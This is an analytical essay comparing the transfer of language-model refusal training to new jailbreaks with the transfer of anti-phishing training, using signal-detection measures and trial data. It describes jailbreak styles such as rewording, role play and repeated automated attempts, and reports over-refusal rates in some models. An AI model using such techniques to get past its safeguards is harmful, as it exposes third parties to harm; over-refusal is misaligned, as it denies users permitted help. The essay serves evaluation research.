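# Does refusal training carry over to new manipulation better than anti-phishing training does?

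## What is being compared, and how can the two be measured alike?

Anti-phishing training teaches employees to recognise deceptive messages and leave them alone. Refusal training is the part of a language model's development that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Both rely on known tricks, but attackers can later invent new ones. The question is whether refusal training carries over to new manipulation better than anti-phishing training does.

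Anyone who uses anti-phishing training as the standard for models assumes that it carries over well. The largest controlled trials give that assumption little support. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports one such trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, in which training lowered the rate of falling for simulated attacks by only about two percentage points. The comparison therefore needs evidence about people as well as models, and a measure that means the same for both.

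### Phishing and the training against it

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link, open a file or give up credentials. Researchers define its scope differently. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, a study of staff at a German state surveying office, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) divide the literature into work on imitation web pages that collect passwords and bank details, and work on messages whose links or attachments deliver malicious software. Either way, the message needs a story, called the pretext or lure, such as a changed holiday policy, a locked account or an unpaid invoice. The pretext can change while the link stays the same.

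Organisations commonly train staff against phishing in two ways. Annual awareness training is a compulsory course on general security, usually taken online. At UC San Diego Health, where Ho and colleagues ran their trial, it consists of videos and quizzes, and the system assigns it again a year after the employee finishes. In embedded training, the organisation sends its staff a simulated phishing message, and anyone who clicks the link is taken immediately to a page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs. The page may contain general tips, an annotated copy of the message, or a question-and-answer exercise. Employees who do not click receive no lesson from that simulation.

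### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, but prediction alone doesn't teach it which requests to decline. Developers teach it this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it produces similar answers itself, and they mix in ordinary conversations so that it does not learn to refuse everything. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can combine these methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares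 plain supervised examples, examples that include reasoning for the safety decision, and preference optimisation.

OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to refuse unsafe requests. The developers first attached the written safety policy to a prompt and told a model to consult it. They recorded the resulting reasoning and answer, and used a judge model to remove unsafe ones. Each training example then paired the recorded reasoning and answer with the original prompt, without the policy, so that the trained model learned to recall the policy without being given it. The developers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing or complying correctly.

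For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to h × s, the product of an answer's helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1. An answer with a severe violation therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little. Earlier models had to choose between full compliance and refusal, and their choice depended heavily on how suspicious the request's wording looked. GPT-5 can instead give general information and leave out the dangerous detail.

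A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaking as turning a plain harmful request into a different prompt, or altering the system's settings, after which a human or automatic judge decides whether the response counts as a success. Jailbreaks that share a method, such as rewording, role play or automated search, form an attack style. A jailbreak is to a harmful request roughly what a pretext is to a malicious link, because the attacker can change the presentation while keeping the same aim. The parallel is imperfect because a phisher deceives an employee who would rather not be involved, while the person jailbreaking a model is its user, and the harm may fall on somebody outside the conversation.

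### Retention, transfer and adaptation

"Does the training generalise?" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. One meaning is retention, which is how much of a training effect remains after time passes or after further training on other things. For employees, the main threat to retention is forgetting over weeks and months. A model's parameters do not decay while it is in use, so for models retention is how much of the effect remains after someone fine-tunes them for another purpose.

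Transfer is how far the effect of training extends to cases unlike those it covered. Testing it in people requires a pretext that was not in the training. For models, researchers use a held-out attack, which is a whole attack style kept out of training and used only afterwards. New wording within a familiar style is a weaker test, just as a new bank's name on the usual locked-account message is a weaker test than an entirely different story.

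Resistance to adaptation is harder still, because the opponent studies the defence and responds to it. *A Phish Scale*, by Steves, Greene and Theofanos at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that phishers keep refining their premises and can tailor them with details from social media and data breaches. Attackers have further advantages against a model, because software can generate thousands of variants and a model with no memory across conversations cannot learn from earlier attempts. A held-out test estimates average performance on new cases fixed in advance, so a defence can score well on it and still fail against an adaptive attack, which searches for the worst case.

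### Skill and suspicion

Any measure of training has to distinguish skill at recognising harm from general wariness. An employee who never opens an email will never fall for phishing, and a model that refuses everything cannot be jailbroken, but neither has learned to tell harmful from harmless. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, separates the skill from the wariness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the theory as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In an inbox, the evidence is the suspicion each message arouses. Phishing arouses more suspicion on average than legitimate email, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold sorts every message correctly.

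Two rates are enough to describe the result. The hit rate H is the share of phishing messages that a person calls phishing, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of genuine messages that the person calls phishing. From them come

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, C, is where the threshold sits relative to their midpoint. A negative C means a readiness to call things harmful, a positive C a leaning towards calling them harmless. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide.

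Take three imaginary trainees, and give each an inbox of 1,000 emails, ten of them phishing.

| Trainee | H | F | d′ | C | Phishing caught (of 10) | Genuine mail flagged (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 8 | 198 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.67 | −0.45 | 9 | about 347 |
| Carla | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 9 | 198 |

Ben catches more phishing than Anna but is no better at telling phishing from genuine mail. He has lowered his threshold for flagging a message, and each extra catch comes with about 149 more false alarms. A test that counted only caught phishing would make him look better trained. Carla catches as much phishing as Ben without flagging more genuine mail than Anna, and only her d′ shows a gain in skill.

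In an extreme case from the German study, four participants marked all 20 screenshots as phishing when only half were, which gave them a perfect detection rate. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, analysts commonly add a half to each count and one to each total. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes this correction for model data. With it, the four participants would score a d′ of exactly 0 and a C of about −1.69. Reinheimer and colleagues excluded these four participants.

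In practice, training can change either d′ or C. Average d′ was 2.13 in the group tested immediately after the German office's tutorial and 1.11 in the group tested beforehand, with no significant difference in C. This is the kind of improvement Carla made. The CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University reports an earlier laboratory experiment in which 28 non-expert users judged ten websites, spent 15 minutes on either training material or email and solitaire, and then judged ten more. The trained group became significantly better at spotting phishing sites but also raised more false alarms, which looks more like Ben's improvement. People differ in suspicion even without training. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, an eye-tracking study of phishing judgements, participants had broadly similar d′ but their criteria varied widely. Canfield (2016), in *Quantifying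 Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, recommends using signal detection to measure what an intervention achieves and how much vulnerability remains.

### The same measure for refusals

For a model, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one, over-refusal, is a false alarm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the formulas this way to 13 models, varying the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Average C was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusal and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. More explicit instructions also made models readier to refuse, but their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones barely changed (d′ was 2.36 for vague instructions and 2.41 for the most detailed).

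The models themselves differed far more in d′, from 0.98 to 4.08, though the top score comes from at most 30 requests and the bottom one from 850. Changing the model can also shift mainly the criterion, C. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, found that between two generations of DeepSeek models d′ rose from 1.27 to 1.32, while C moved from 0.49 to 0.76, towards acting.

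Figures on open models from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) show how much this matters for jailbreaks. The study put both harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers, so it gives both rates under attack. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 16.6% of the harmful requests and refused 16.8% of the harmless ones. Apertus-8B complied with 31.8% and refused 5.3%. By attack success alone, Olmo is nearly twice as safe. But if every response short of harmful compliance counts as a refusal, d′ is about 1.93 for Olmo and 2.09 for Apertus, with C near 0 and 0.57. The two models separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well, and Apertus is less inclined to refuse. GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.2% of the harmful requests but refused 56% of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the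 "harmless" labels in the data.

Extra refusal training can likewise make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of rewording. The model refused 3% of borderline harmless requests before fine-tuning, 22% after training on a mix with 5% refusals, and 61% after training on a mix with 30% refusals. The 5% mix had already reduced the attack's success rate to zero, so the additional refusals could not lower it further.

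The mapping is imperfect for newer models. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question or a safe partial answer as a non-refusal, so harmless general advice in response to a dangerous request counts as a miss. A low hit rate for models trained on OpenAI's newer reward does not necessarily mean that they produced anything harmful.

### Why click rates and attack success rates do not compare

Most studies report a simpler measure than d′, either the click rate (the share of employees who clicked) or the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complied). These percentages count different things, so a 10% click rate and a 60% attack success rate would not show that people are more robust than models.

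A click rate is an average across people for a particular set of messages, and the choice of messages can affect it more than training does. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, some lures drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients and others from more than 30%. Steves and colleagues attribute much of this kind of variation to how few warning signs a message contains and how well its premise fits the reader's work. A fake invoice, for example, is far more convincing to someone who pays invoices. A click rate may therefore fall only because the latest message was easy to spot, irrelevant to most staff or too similar to an earlier one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations from learning only if an untrained control group receives the same messages. Click rates also leave out false alarms, because a simulated campaign does not count the genuine emails that warier staff ignore.

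An attack success rate usually gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met, often after many attempts at each. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The higher figure came from the best of 392 responses per request, the lower from a single response. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance overall. The researchers also sent requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Many requests in that set were not clearly harmful to begin with, which is another reason to distrust the percentage on its own.

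The number of attempts matters in ordinary cases too. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, GPT-4o complied with 57% of harmful requests after one automatic rewording and 88% within 20, though a different automatic judge put the second figure at 65%. Counting repeated attempts also raises the failure rate for people. In the median simulation at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of recipients clicked the phishing link, but more than 56% of employees clicked at least once over the eight-month study.

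d′ should not be calculated by combining a hit rate from the best of 20 attacks with a false-alarm rate from single harmless requests. People and models can be compared by the change that training makes, measured against an untrained control that faces the same cases with the same number of tries. If training raises d′ by 1.0 on the tricks it covered and by 0.3 on tricks it did not, 30% of the gain has carried over, and that proportion means much the same for a hospital's staff as for a language model.

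## Does anti-phishing training stop people clicking?

In the large randomised trials, anti-phishing training lowers click rates slightly or not at all. Laboratory experiments and before-and-after studies inside companies report much bigger gains. The effect is still disputed, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) gathers experts' views on what it calls the phishing training debate.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

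Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 full-time employees between January and October 2023, including doctors, nurses, and finance, IT and administrative staff. Their organisation sent each of them one simulated phishing message about once a month for eight months, drawn from a pool of ten. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

The organisation randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 and kept them there throughout. Members of the control group who clicked saw a "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, with a different format for each group. The generic static lesson was a page of tips, and the generic interactive lesson took the employee through questions about a sample email. The two contextual lessons used the same layouts but pointed out the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for. The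 organisation also randomly split each group into four tracks that received the messages in different orders, so trained and untrained staff faced the same messages in the same months.

Employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of failing than the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950, where 1 means no difference). Their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The statistical model controlled for the message, the month, the track and the employee's previous failures, and excluded the first month, when nobody had yet seen a lesson.

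| Group | Failure rate, averaged over the ten messages | Lessons completed | Median time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | none given | none given |
| Generic static | 12.2% | 32.6% | 7 seconds |
| Generic interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0 seconds |
| Contextual static | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10 seconds |
| Contextual interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% | 6 seconds |

The format made almost no difference. The best and worst of the four formats differed by only 0.3 points, and tailoring the lesson to the email the employee had fallen for did not visibly help.

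The 1.7-point difference is the effect of running the programme, which is smaller than the effect of a lesson on someone who receives it. The training groups clicked 15,332 times, and 9,049 of those clicks were someone's first, so roughly four in ten of their members never clicked and never saw a lesson. The control group also had some training, because all staff had to take the annual course, though those who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had not. An error page after a suspicious link may also have put some people on their guard. Each of these things narrows the gap between the groups. Still, an organisation that buys such a programme gets its overall effect, which here was fewer than two clicks avoided per hundred messages.

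### Who reads the lesson?

Employees completed only 24% of training sessions. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 5.5% lasted longer than a minute and a half. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although browsers that block scripts may account for some of these. Boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate, because employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

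The few employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues in the interactive groups who had not finished one (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). But each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (odds ratio 1.185, interval 1.110 to 1.266).

Nobody assigned employees at random to finish a lesson, so these results don't establish that interactive lessons work or that static ones do harm. People who answer every question on a page they could close may be more careful with email in general, and if so, they would have clicked less even without the lesson. The finding about static lessons has a different selection problem. An employee can complete several embedded lessons only by clicking on several phishing messages, so those who complete many tend to be people who are easily caught.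 The model adjusts for the number of past failures, but that number is only a rough measure of how susceptible someone is.

Ho and colleagues argue that selection is not the whole explanation. If careful people were both more likely to finish lessons and less likely to click, those who finished a static lesson should also have done better, but they did not (odds ratio 1.059, with an interval that includes 1). The argument has some force, but it depends on the two formats selecting the same sort of person. Finishing a static page takes a scroll and a click, while finishing an interactive one means answering all its questions, and in the generic versions only half as many people finished the interactive lesson as the static one. Those who finished the interactive lesson may have been more conscientious to begin with.

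Because people were assigned at random, it is fairer to compare everyone given interactive lessons with everyone given static ones. The two groups' failure rates are almost identical, but this does not rule out a real benefit. Only about a fifth of sessions were completed, so a 19% reduction among the finishers would lower the group's average failure rate by less than half a percentage point. The trial therefore leaves open whether interactive training would work on people who had to finish it.

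### A company where trained staff clicked more

The San Diego result is mildly positive compared with that of an earlier, longer trial. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails in random order. Half the employees, chosen at random, went to a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment. The page explained the mistake and offered tips, a video and quizzes, all voluntary. The other half did not see the page.

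Employees assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, and the others clicked 3,087 times. The two halves were nearly equal in size, so these are about 6.1% and 5.2% of messages. The training half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155. The difference was mainly among people who fell for more than one message. Any effect of the training page would have to appear in this group, because nobody saw the page before their first mistake. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

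Lain and his co-authors suggest that the lesson made people click more because it gave them a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had just blocked a real attack. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because only 151 of the 1,000 people approached completed the questionnaire, and it did not test whether those who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

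In the same trial, the company also tested warnings, placing them above the simulated phishing emails of two-thirds of the participants, again chosen at random. Participants without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times and those with a detailed one 1,289 times, a fall of around two-thirds. This probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the company attached warnings only to its own simulations and not to genuine emails that looked suspicious, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a test. Even so, a warning shown with the email did far more to reduce clicking than a lesson given after an earlier mistake.

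Ho and colleagues cite an older randomised trial with similar findings. Caputo and others used static lessons and found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds of simulated phishing.

### The reminder and the lesson

A lesson shown after a mistake gives the employee advice, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and that their employer is watching. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the advice from that of the reminder in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company to nine groups and sent everyone the same three simulated phishing emails, in random order, over six weeks. Some groups got the usual immediate lesson and some got it the next morning. Other groups got no lesson, but employees in them who entered their credentials received an email warning that a second failure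 would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that it had been tested.

The analysis covers people who had failed at least one test. Among those who received only immediate training, 0.7% (one of 151) entered their credentials in all three tests, compared with 7.9% (about ten of 127) in the control group. This large difference in percentages comes from only about eleven people. Similar shares of the two groups entered their credentials exactly twice (21.2% and 23.6%), and the difference in clicks was not statistically significant.

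The warning email worked at least as well as the lesson, although it contained no teaching. Of those who received the warning, 6.6% clicked in all three tests, compared with 12.6% of those given the lesson and 15.0% of the control group. The warning and lesson groups did not differ significantly in entering credentials. A lesson that arrived the next day also worked about as well as an immediate one, which counts against the theory that people learn best at the moment of the mistake. Rewarding correct reports with a box of chocolates made no difference.

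In interviews with 25 participants, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, almost everyone who had seen the training page admitted they had not read it. Several said they had no time or had closed the page as soon as they realised it was a test. Those who did read it already knew the advice and had still fallen for all three emails. The researchers conclude that embedded training helps by reminding people, and that people click more out of inattention than ignorance.

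That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment did not test a reminder on its own. The warning emails threatened a consequence and were copied to the employee's manager, which may be why employees took more care. The experiment also did not measure how participants treated genuine email. The threat may have lowered C, making people warier of all email, without raising d′.

### Compulsory training and harder messages

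In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied compulsory training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group of 6,023 watched lectures and took a quiz. Another group of 6,026 also worked through interactive exercises with sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 received its training only after the test. The test was a single simulated phishing message, sent to each employee within three months of the training.

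Among the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.450). The interactive exercises made no clear difference either (10.4% clicked with them and 10.6% without). The trained employees reported slightly more of the messages (9.7% against 8.9%), but that could also be chance.

How hard a message was to spot as phishing mattered much more. The firm's security staff rated 19 message templates on the NIST Phish Scale, which scores a message on its warning signs and how well it fits the reader's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

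The paper's title overstates what its data show. The control group had only 462 people, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more. A benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health is well within that range. Training may also have helped with hard messages, where help was most needed. The gap in click rates between hard and easy messages was nine to ten points smaller among trained staff than in the control group, partly because trained staff clicked more on easy messages and partly because they seem to have clicked less on hard ones. Rozema and Davis treat the overall interaction between training and difficulty as unsupported, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the templates were evenly distributed, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard message, so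 a larger trial would have to confirm the pattern before anyone relied on it.

### The evidence in favour

In laboratory experiments, training has clearly improved people's ability to detect phishing. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, reviewed the experiments published up to early 2020 and pooled ten on training, each with a comparison group. On average, the trained groups did better by 0.68 standard deviations for emails, conventionally a medium to large effect, and by 1.68 for websites, a very large one. However, results varied widely between experiments, and some comparison groups had received an older kind of training instead of none.

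A more recent meta-analysis, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg's *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (2024), combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training in general. It found an overall effect of 0.75 on the same kind of scale (Cohen's d, not the d′ of signal detection). The effect was 1.02 (interval 0.58 to 1.46) for knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behaviour, but 0.36 (interval −0.09 to 0.80) for behaviour itself. In *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the researchers report that 48 of the studies measured precursors and 33 measured behaviour, either objectively, as with click rates, or through self-reports. The method of delivery made no significant difference.

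The interval for behaviour is too wide to support the conclusion by Prümmer and her colleagues that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. The average effect of 0.36 would lower the 13.8% failure rate of the control group in San Diego to about 7.7%, but the interval allows for anything from 16% to under 4%. The large trials are much more precise. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the 0.905 odds ratio from UC San Diego Health by √3/π puts it on the same scale and gives an effect of about 0.055. That is less than a sixth of the average for behaviour and about a twentieth of the effect on knowledge and attitudes.

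The most striking favourable workplace result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. The companies sent simulated phishing messages every month, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of messages that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January, before the compulsory training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, a reduction the researchers put at 52%.

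No untrained group received the same messages, so we can't tell what would have happened without the courses. The messages also varied in difficulty. The study used 31 templates, with success rates from 0% to 36%, and different groups received different templates at different times. A few easier-to-spot templates late in the year could produce much of the drop. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Tóth and colleagues report that messages with different emotional and contextual cues all lost effectiveness at a similar pace, which makes a change in the mix of cues a less likely explanation. However, templates that share a cue can still differ widely in difficulty.

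They also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one message did not fall for another, and credit the immediate feedback. Without a control group, that figure is weak evidence that the feedback helped. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked did so only once, although half the participants had no training, and the untrained half had fewer repeat clickers. Most people who make an occasional mistake don't repeat it within a handful of tests, with or without training. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks, which is better evidence of a benefit. Training may explain the difference, though newcomers also know less about what a normal message from their employer looks like.

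Experiments published in the journal *MIS Quarterly* suggest that anti-phishing training may fall short because of who receives it. The University of South Florida's *Falling for "fake" phishing* (2025) describes three that compared immediate feedback for those who clicked with later feedback for everyone. Later feedback for everyone protected people better, and the benefit lasted for months. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, so a chance run of easy messages probably doesn't explain the result. However, the participants were thousands of students, who may differ from employees who have had years of simulated phishing. KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training, supplied the software licences and some of the funding.

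It is still plausible that the training fails partly because it reaches too few people. In a typical month at UC San Diego Health, nine employees in ten did not click on a simulated phishing email and so received no lesson. But reach cannot be the whole problem, because the financial technology firm trained thousands of people before testing them and found no clear benefit.

### Why the results disagree

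The lack of a control group explains the largest gains reported from workplaces. Ho and colleagues point out that several earlier company studies also watched click rates fall over time without an untrained group for comparison, so the rates may have fallen because the messages were easier to spot. The lack of a control group does not explain the large effects found in laboratory experiments, because those experiments had comparison groups.

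Differences in attention explain some of the remaining gap between laboratory and workplace results. Laboratory volunteers set time aside to learn, and those in the Carnegie Mellon experiment spent 15 minutes on the material, while the typical employee at UC San Diego Health spent less than ten seconds. But inattention does not seem to be the main obstacle, because compulsory training produced no clear improvement at the financial technology firm, where almost 90% of the staff assigned to it completed the programme. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice did not help noticeably at the Swiss company either, although that comparison was small.

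How well training appears to work probably depends most on the outcome measured. Laboratory participants who are asked to sort emails into phishing and legitimate already know that some are fake, but employees working through an inbox have to become suspicious before they can use what they know about warning signs. This account fits the gap between knowledge and behaviour in the meta-analysis, and the interviewees who knew the rules but failed every test. It also fits the large effect of warnings, which make employees suspicious at the moment they need to be. No trial has yet confirmed it directly by randomly assigning employees to training and then giving the same employees both a sorting task and an unannounced simulation.

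A fourth difference, which has had less attention, is that the employees in the large trials were not beginners. The two companies that worked with Lain had already run simulated phishing before the trials began, and the staff in San Diego took a compulsory course every year. The trials therefore measured the effect of additional training, and are weak evidence about people who have never had any. Two of the studies reviewed by Baki and Verma found that training improved the performance of novices and intermediate users but not of experts, so a first course may help more than later ones. For workforces that organisations train year after year, the best estimate is still a reduction of one or two percentage points, and the true effect could be zero.

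## How quickly does anti-phishing training wear off?

Training makes people better at sorting phishing from genuine email, but they seem to lose about half of that improvement within four months. Some of the rest probably lasts longer. It is much less certain whether the effect on clicking fades in the same way, because trials that count clicks find so little benefit to begin with. More frequent sessions should help if training works and then fades, but not if it barely changes clicking at all.

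### A German office over twelve months

Reinheimer and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, at a German state surveying office. In October 2018, the office began sending its roughly 2,200 employees to a compulsory three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. Instructors taught staff to read the address behind a link and recognise dangerous attachments, then showed them example messages and asked someone to justify the verdict on each. This was the office's first security programme for all staff, so its employees were closer to beginners than those in the large click-rate trials.

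The researchers tested different people at each interval so that practice at the test would not be mistaken for memory of the tutorial. Each participant judged 20 screenshots, ten of them phishing, while playing an office worker. Of the 409 participants, 268 were in the six groups that had no further training before their test.

| When tested | People | d′ | Share of the initial gain left | p-value against the group tested before |
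|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – | – |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% | below 0.001 |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% | 0.034 |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% | 0.123 |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% | 0.155 |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% | 0.060 |

Participants caught 62% of the phishing messages before the tutorial and 80% immediately after it. Their criterion, or how readily they labelled a message as phishing, did not differ significantly between the groups tested up to eight months after the tutorial (p = 0.623), so they lost some skill at telling phishing from legitimate messages, not just wariness.

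Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect wears off after six months. They recommend a reminder at that point. They also question standards that usually require training only once a year, such as the payment card industry's. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, went further and reported that the improvement "had disappeared" by six months.

The data don't show that the training's effect had worn off by six months. A p-value above 0.05 means chance could plausibly explain a difference, not that there is no difference. With groups this small, a rough 95% interval for the gain remaining at six months runs from −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no effect and most of the original improvement. The four-month score is statistically significant and the six-month score is not, but they differ by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. The four-month result is also uncertain, because the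 researchers compared several groups without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The score at twelve months was slightly higher than at six or eight, although the twelve-month group had received no reminder. The 127 people tested at those three points averaged about 1.45, which is 0.34 above the starting level, with a rough uncertainty range of 0 to 0.7. The best estimate is that a third of the gain remains from six months onwards, with no sign of further decline.

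The drop from 2.13 to about 1.45 is hard to attribute to chance, but differences between the groups may explain some of it. The people tested before and straight after the tutorial came from later sessions, held mostly for staff who could not attend in October. Those tested four months or more after the tutorial had all attended in October. The tests were also voluntary, and only about one in five employees took part.

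As in the laboratory experiments, participants knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots showed the address behind each link. An employee who no longer thought to check links at work could still have done well on the test.

### Five months, or one?

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, tested university students five months after training to find out when, between four and six months, the effect wears off. The students took an online version of the German course and had to pass exercises in each chapter before starting the next. Their average d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and was still 2.47 five months later, so they kept 86% of the gain.

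This improvement looks far more durable than the result at the surveying office, and the compulsory exercises may have helped. But the analysis covers only 16 of the 46 students who started the study, and those 16 may have been the most motivated. They also judged the same screenshots all three times, and no untrained group did the same, so some of the lasting improvement may come from practice at the test. Berens and colleagues recommend a reminder closer to six months than four, but their study is too small to establish the best time.

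Their results for individual tricks are more informative than the average. Before the course, the students caught 73% of the fake addresses that had a real brand name in the wrong place. They caught 95% straight after it and 98% at five months. For slightly misspelt addresses, such as vodafon.de for vodafone.de, the rate rose from 46% to 71%, then fell to 42% at five months. There were only a few screenshots of each kind, so the percentages are rough. The contrast is still plausible, because someone who understands which part of an address identifies the website can keep using that rule, whereas spotting a missing letter takes close attention every time. Different parts of the same course may therefore wear off at very different speeds.

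*Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training* (Zhang, 2018) gives a much shorter estimate, concluding that any benefit disappears within a month. Students in three university classes answered 20 security questions a week before a lesson, right after it, and again 15, 30 or 45 days later, depending on the class. Average scores rose from about 12.5 to between 14.1 and 14.7, then fell to about 12.9.

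Several problems weaken that conclusion. The class tested at 45 days still scored significantly higher than before the lesson, which Zhang attributes to less motivated students having stopped attending. Reinheimer and colleagues list the study among those in which an effect was still perceptible after 45 days. The first two tests used the same quiz and the third used different questions, so some of the initial rise may have come from seeing the questions twice. That would help explain why scores had fallen nearly to their starting level by day 15 and were no lower at day 45. The quiz also tested knowledge of security and did not ask students to detect phishing.

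### Do reminders restore the effect?

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four more groups a reminder and tested them immediately afterwards. One group read an illustrated text, one watched a video that presented the same material as a story, and one explored two interactive examples of phishing emails. The fourth read a text with only the advice on detection, designed to take three minutes instead of eight.

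Average d′ rose significantly from its pre-tutorial level of 1.11 to between 1.7 and 1.8 after the video and the interactive examples, and to 1.61 after the longer text. The rise to 1.56 after the short text was not significant (p = 0.075), but the formats did not differ significantly from one another. The interactive examples also moved C from 0.12 to −0.43, so people who had just used them were more willing to call any message phishing.

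The researchers tested the first three groups again after another six months. Among people whose two tests they could match, d′ was 1.77 for the video, 1.96 for the interactive examples and about 1.9 for the longer text. The researchers recommended the video and the interactive examples, and the office decided to send both to all employees every six months. In their discussion, the researchers treat the effect of the longer text as having worn off, although they report a significant effect for that format too in their results (p = 0.009).

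These figures are weak evidence that reminders work. The matched groups had only 12 to 17 people each, and the researchers compared them with people who had not yet taken the tutorial. A better test of the reminder would compare them with people who took the tutorial but got no reminder. That group scored 1.55 at twelve months, and a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The paper also gives averages that don't depend on matching each person's two tests, and the gap almost disappears in these, with scores of 1.54 to 1.73 with a reminder and 1.55 to 1.60 without. A short reminder may well be worth eight minutes of an employee's time, but the study doesn't establish that its effect lasts another six months.

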